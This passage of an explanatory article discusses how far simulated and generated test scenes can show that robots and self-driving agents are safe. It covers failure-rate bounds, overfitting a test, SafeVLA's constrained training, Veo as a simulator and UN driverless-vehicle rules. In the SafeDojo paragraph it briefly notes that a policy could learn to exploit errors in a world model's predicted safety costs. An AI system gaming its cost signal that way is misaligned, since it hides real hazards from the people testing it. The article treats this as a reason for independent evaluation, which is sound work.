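This bound also applies to the cut-in example. The agent had no crashes in the 500 runs without a cut-in, which is compatible with a crash rate of up to 0.6% in such drives, or 150 times the estimate of 1 in 25,000. The test therefore measured the danger from cut-ins quite well, but the total crash rate could be much higher than that estimate.

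The bound also requires independent tests. Suppose a household robot completes 100 runs in each of 50 houses without an accident. If each house is either safe for the robot or not, the tester has 50 independent observations instead of 5,000, so the upper limit is 6% instead of 0.06%.

Scenes from a single generator have a more serious limitation. If a share $u$ of real situations is of a kind that the generator never produces, a clean record allows a failure rate of up to

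$$(1-u)\,\frac{3}{n} + u$$

If $u$ is 1%, the limit is about 1.3% after 1,000 tests and still about 1% after a million, because more tests reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance. Even this formula assumes that the generator reproduces the other 99% of situations at their real frequencies and that the simulator has no errors.

### How training spoils a test

A test also loses its value if the agent's training adapts to it. If a developer trains the agent on the scenes it failed, rerunning the test mostly shows whether the agent has learned those particular scenes. The fix may also work in other scenes, but the developer needs to test the agent on new ones to confirm that.

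Retraining on one generator's failures can also be misleading when the scenes are new. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) used a generative model to search for racetracks on which their agent did badly. The agent's reward was 0.13 on the worst track, which was full of sharp corners, and 0.99 on the best. They then trained new agents only on tracks where crashes were common, and the crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04. The new agents drove more slowly, which reduced their reward by 5% but would probably help on other tracks too. But all the tracks came from the same generative model, so the experiment didn't test how the agents would handle kinds of corner that the model never generates.

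A developer can overfit to a test without training on it, by choosing between versions of the agent. Suppose every version fails 4% of the time. One version has only a 1.7% chance of passing 100 tests, so passing them all would normally be good evidence that its failure rate is below 4%. But if the developer tries 50 such versions, each on new scenes, the chance that at least one passes all 100 tests is 57%. The 3/n bound does not apply to a version that the developer selected because it passed.

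Tuning on part of a test is a milder problem. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) tests rules that choose safer actions for a household robot, using 532 episodes for each combination of rule and robot version. The researchers tuned the rules' coefficients on about 10% of the episodes, then reported results on all of them. If tuning raised the scores on that tenth by 10 points, the overall score would be too high by only one point. Leaving those roughly 53 episodes out of the reported results would have avoided any such error.

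### Training under a safety constraint

An agent can also train directly on the safety rules that the test will apply. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this with simulated household robots that search for objects and pick them up. Besides a reward for completing the task, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each safety violation, such as repeatedly hitting the walls of a narrow corner, knocking over fragile objects next to the target or touching a hot stove. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping each type of cost below a limit:

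$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t)\right] \leq b_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost of a violation of type $i$ and $b_i$ is the limit. In practice, the algorithm combines reward and cost in a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lambda \geq 0}\; \left[-J(\pi_\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i \left(J_{c_i}(\pi_\theta) - b_i\right)\right]$$

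Each multiplier $\lambda_i$ sets how heavily violations are penalized. It rises while the average cost is above the limit $b_i$ and falls once the cost is below it, so that training can put more weight on the task. (The formula in the paper omits $b_i$, but without it the multiplier could never fall.) The researchers set the limit at 20% of the cost that an earlier method, FLaRe, had reached by training for success alone, which gave a limit of about 2.3 in the search task.

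The table compares this method with FLaRe and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward. Cost is the average total per episode.

| Task | FLaRe: success, cost | FLaRe with penalty: success, cost | SafeVLA: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

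Summed over the three tasks, violations per episode fell by 83.6% compared with FLaRe, and the success rate rose slightly in each task. (A second table in the paper gives 9.0 violations instead of 8.1 for the last task, which would make the reduction 82.1%.) The robot still averaged about eight violations per episode in the hardest task, so it is much safer than FLaRe's robot but not safe enough to work near people.

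A limit on the average also permits a few very bad episodes. An average of two violations could mean two in every episode, or 100 in one episode out of 50. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticizes this kind of objective for leaving violations in place or making the robot too cautious. Its method estimates from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe. The policy pursues reward where the robot can do so safely, and concentrates on recovery near unsafe situations. On five benchmarks, its safety cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 points higher.

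### How different SafeVLA's test was

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their robot in ProcTHOR houses. They used a collection of 150,000 houses and a library of 800,000 3D models, so the robot probably did not memorize individual rooms. Varied training scenes mattered on the search task. When they trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its cost on the normal test was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate was 64.5% instead of 86.5%.

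They also changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test scenes, separately and together. Averaged over these changes, the cost rose from 1.9 to 2.9 in the search task, from 0.4 to 0.9 in the pick-up task and from 9.0 to 11.1 in the combined task. The researchers describe the effect as limited, and the costs were still far below FLaRe's in unaltered scenes. But changing only the appearance of the scenes more than doubled the cost in the pick-up task.

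None of these changes affects the layout of the houses or the physics. Among the test sets described earlier, which are ordered by their distance from the training scenes, this one falls between new scenes from the same generator and scenes with objects from another source. The test also contains the same five types of hazard as training and counts violations by the same rules. If those rules omit something, such as a drawer closing on a hand, the robot is not trained to avoid it and the test will not detect it.

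In another test, the robots received unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. FLaRe's robot accumulated an average cost of 71.7, compared with 2.2 for SafeVLA's. This is good evidence that SafeVLA's safe behaviour does not depend on the robot knowing how to complete its task.

The researchers also ran the pick-up policy on a real robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success rate or number of violations. They had replaced the raw camera images with estimates of the objects' positions from other software, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the robot's own vision works outside the simulator.

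In *SafeDojo* (2026), a policy trains under a similar constraint inside a video world model that also predicts the safety costs. A test outside the world model is therefore even more important, since the policy could learn to exploit errors in the predicted costs as well as in the predicted images.

### Keeping a test independent

These failures suggest several rules for anyone who wants to use generated scenes as evidence of safety:

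- **Use a second source.** Take at least part of the test from a generator and a simulator that nobody used for training. Check that they do not share object libraries, recordings or a pretrained model with the training scenes.
- **Keep two collections.** Use one to search for failures and improve the agent. Keep the other closed until the agent is finished, and use it only to estimate failure rates.
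- **Retire what the agent has learned from.** When a test failure goes into training, remove that scene and its near-copies from the test. Check the repair with a new search, starting from different seeds and preferably using a different method.
- **Decide in advance.** Fix the version of the agent, the number of runs and the definition of a failure before the test begins. Report how many versions took the test.
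- **Take the safety limits from outside.** A limit defined as a fraction of another robot's violations, as in SafeVLA, measures progress but not safety. A limit on how hard a robot may press against a person, for example, should come from data on injuries.
- **Let someone else choose the scenes.** A developer who knows the test can design for it, even with the best intentions.

The closed collection also becomes less reliable each time a developer sees the agent's score on it and changes the agent, because some information about the test enters the design. A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" reveals less than one that reports every failure, but it also gives developers less help in fixing those failures. This is another reason to keep the search for failures separate from the final estimate.

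### How well a video model predicts real tests

A simulated test is useful only if its results match reality. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) compared simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy for a two-armed robot. Their simulator was Veo 2, Google's video generator, which they trained further on robot recordings to predict what the robot's four cameras would show after a given series of movements.

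Each simulated trial starts with real or edited images of a scene. The policy chooses its movements, Veo predicts the next images, and the policy responds to them. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded. The policies had learned from human demonstrations on real robots, not from practice inside Veo, so they could not have learned to exploit its errors.

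In 80 combinations of familiar scenes and instructions, Veo ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. But the predicted rates were all lower than the real ones, so they are not reliable estimates of how often the robot will succeed.

The researchers then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They rebuilt these scenes with real objects to check the predictions. To measure errors in ranking, they used

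$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the model ranks } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, or of one policy under condition $i$. For each item, the formula finds the wrongly ranked partner with the largest real difference, and then averages these differences. A value of zero means a perfect ranking.

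For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the MMRV across the kinds of change was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. Veo correctly predicted that new objects would reduce success the most and soft toys the least. But the correlation rests on only four kinds of change, or five conditions if the unaltered scenes count as one. Unrelated numbers would correlate at least this strongly about 14% of the time with four points and 6% with five, so the comparison of different policies is stronger evidence than this correlation.

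The videos also helped explain failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana instead. The robot models in LIBERO-Plus made the same mistake when they competently went for the wrong object.

### Safety tests that would be dangerous in reality

Choromanski and colleagues also used Veo for situations that nobody should stage with a real person or an expensive object. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can process images, selected the test scenes. Each had to contain a hazard that the robot could recognize only from the image and the instruction together. An instruction to pour bleach on a laptop would not qualify, because a filter could reject it from its wording alone, before the robot moved.

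In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The simulated gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was still on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes.

This shows that Veo can reveal real hazards, but not how many it misses, because the researchers only checked failures that the simulator had predicted. To estimate the misses, they would also have to recreate scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely and count how often the real robot did not. Misses matter more than false alarms for a safety claim because they can expose users to hazards, whereas a false alarm only wastes some time recreating the scene.

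Veo's known errors make it plausible that these tests miss some dangers. Veo has difficulty simulating contact, particularly with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Eight-second episodes also leave out dangers that develop slowly, such as when the robot puts a cup too close to the edge of a table and knocks it off a minute later.

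A later system extends the comparison to policies from other developers. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* tested eight general-purpose policies in 4,188 simulated trials, using a vision-language model to judge them. The scores correlated at 0.989 with RoboArena, a ranking based on real robots.

A high correlation between simulated and real results is very useful for choosing between policies, but it cannot establish a failure rate. If three policies fail in 2%, 4% and 6% of real trials and in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated ones, the correlation is perfect, although the simulator underestimates each failure rate by half. The overall success rate also mostly reflects common situations, so a simulator can rank policies well by it and still be wrong about the rare situations that cause injuries.

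### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

If a tester runs some scenes both in simulation and in reality, the differences can be used to correct a much larger simulated test. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied this idea to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, which appeared in October 2025, shortly before the Veo study. The basic estimate is

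$$\hat{S}_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the average success $f$ over $N$ simulated trials. The second is the average difference between the real result $y$ and the simulated one in $n$ paired trials.

For example, suppose the robot succeeds in 52% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 62 times in reality and 54 times in simulation, so the simulator underestimates its success rate by 8 points, and the corrected estimate is 60%. If the simulated and real results disagree in 16 of the 100 pairs, the 95% margin is about 7.7 points. The 100 real trials alone would give a margin of 9.5 points, and the tester would need about 150 real trials to match the combined estimate's margin.

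The benefit depends on the simulated and real results agreeing in individual scenes, not just on average. If the results disagreed in 30 of the 100 pairs, this formula would give a less precise estimate than the real trials alone. The tester can reduce this problem by giving the simulated results less weight. Badithela and colleagues report that their method reduced the number of real trials needed by roughly 20 to 25%.

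That saving is useful for measuring ordinary success, but it does little for rare accidents. If an accident happens once in 25,000 trials, 100 real trials will almost certainly contain none. The correction then has no data on whether the simulator predicts such accidents correctly, so a tester has to stage dangers with props or on a test track.

### What developers and regulators do

In Waymo's simulator based on Genie 3, engineers can change how the car drives, rearrange the other road users or change the weather by describing it. The simulator is well suited to finding failures, because engineers can recreate many of them on a test track and discard false alarms. The share of simulated drives that the car passes would be harder to use as evidence of safety, because engineers would need to know how often each situation occurs on real roads and to compare the simulated results with real tests,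 as was done for Veo.

Regulators have begun to set conditions for such evidence. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. They must support their safety case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and must monitor and report how their vehicles perform after approval.

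The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply the rules accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision. WAM expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, while a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027.

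The European Union, which supported the new rules, adopted its own regulation for fully automated vehicles in 2022 (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426). It also requires manufacturers that rely on simulation to show that the simulation is credible, including by comparing its results with physical tests.

A simulator that reproduces physical tests accurately may be credible, but it does not provide an independent test if the car was trained in it. The earlier UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, partly addresses this problem. The manufacturer knows the types of test, such as a cut-in, but the organisation that conducts the approval tests chooses the specific parameters, such as speeds and distances. This makes it harder to tune a car to particular scenarios, although a car could still depend on the standard types.

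Monitoring after approval provides evidence that doesn't depend on a scene generator, and robotaxi fleets are becoming large enough to make that evidence useful. The Korea Herald cites an International Energy Agency estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. If each drove about 34,000 miles, together they would reach the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But those vehicles belong to several companies and run different software, so their combined record would not establish the safety of any one system.
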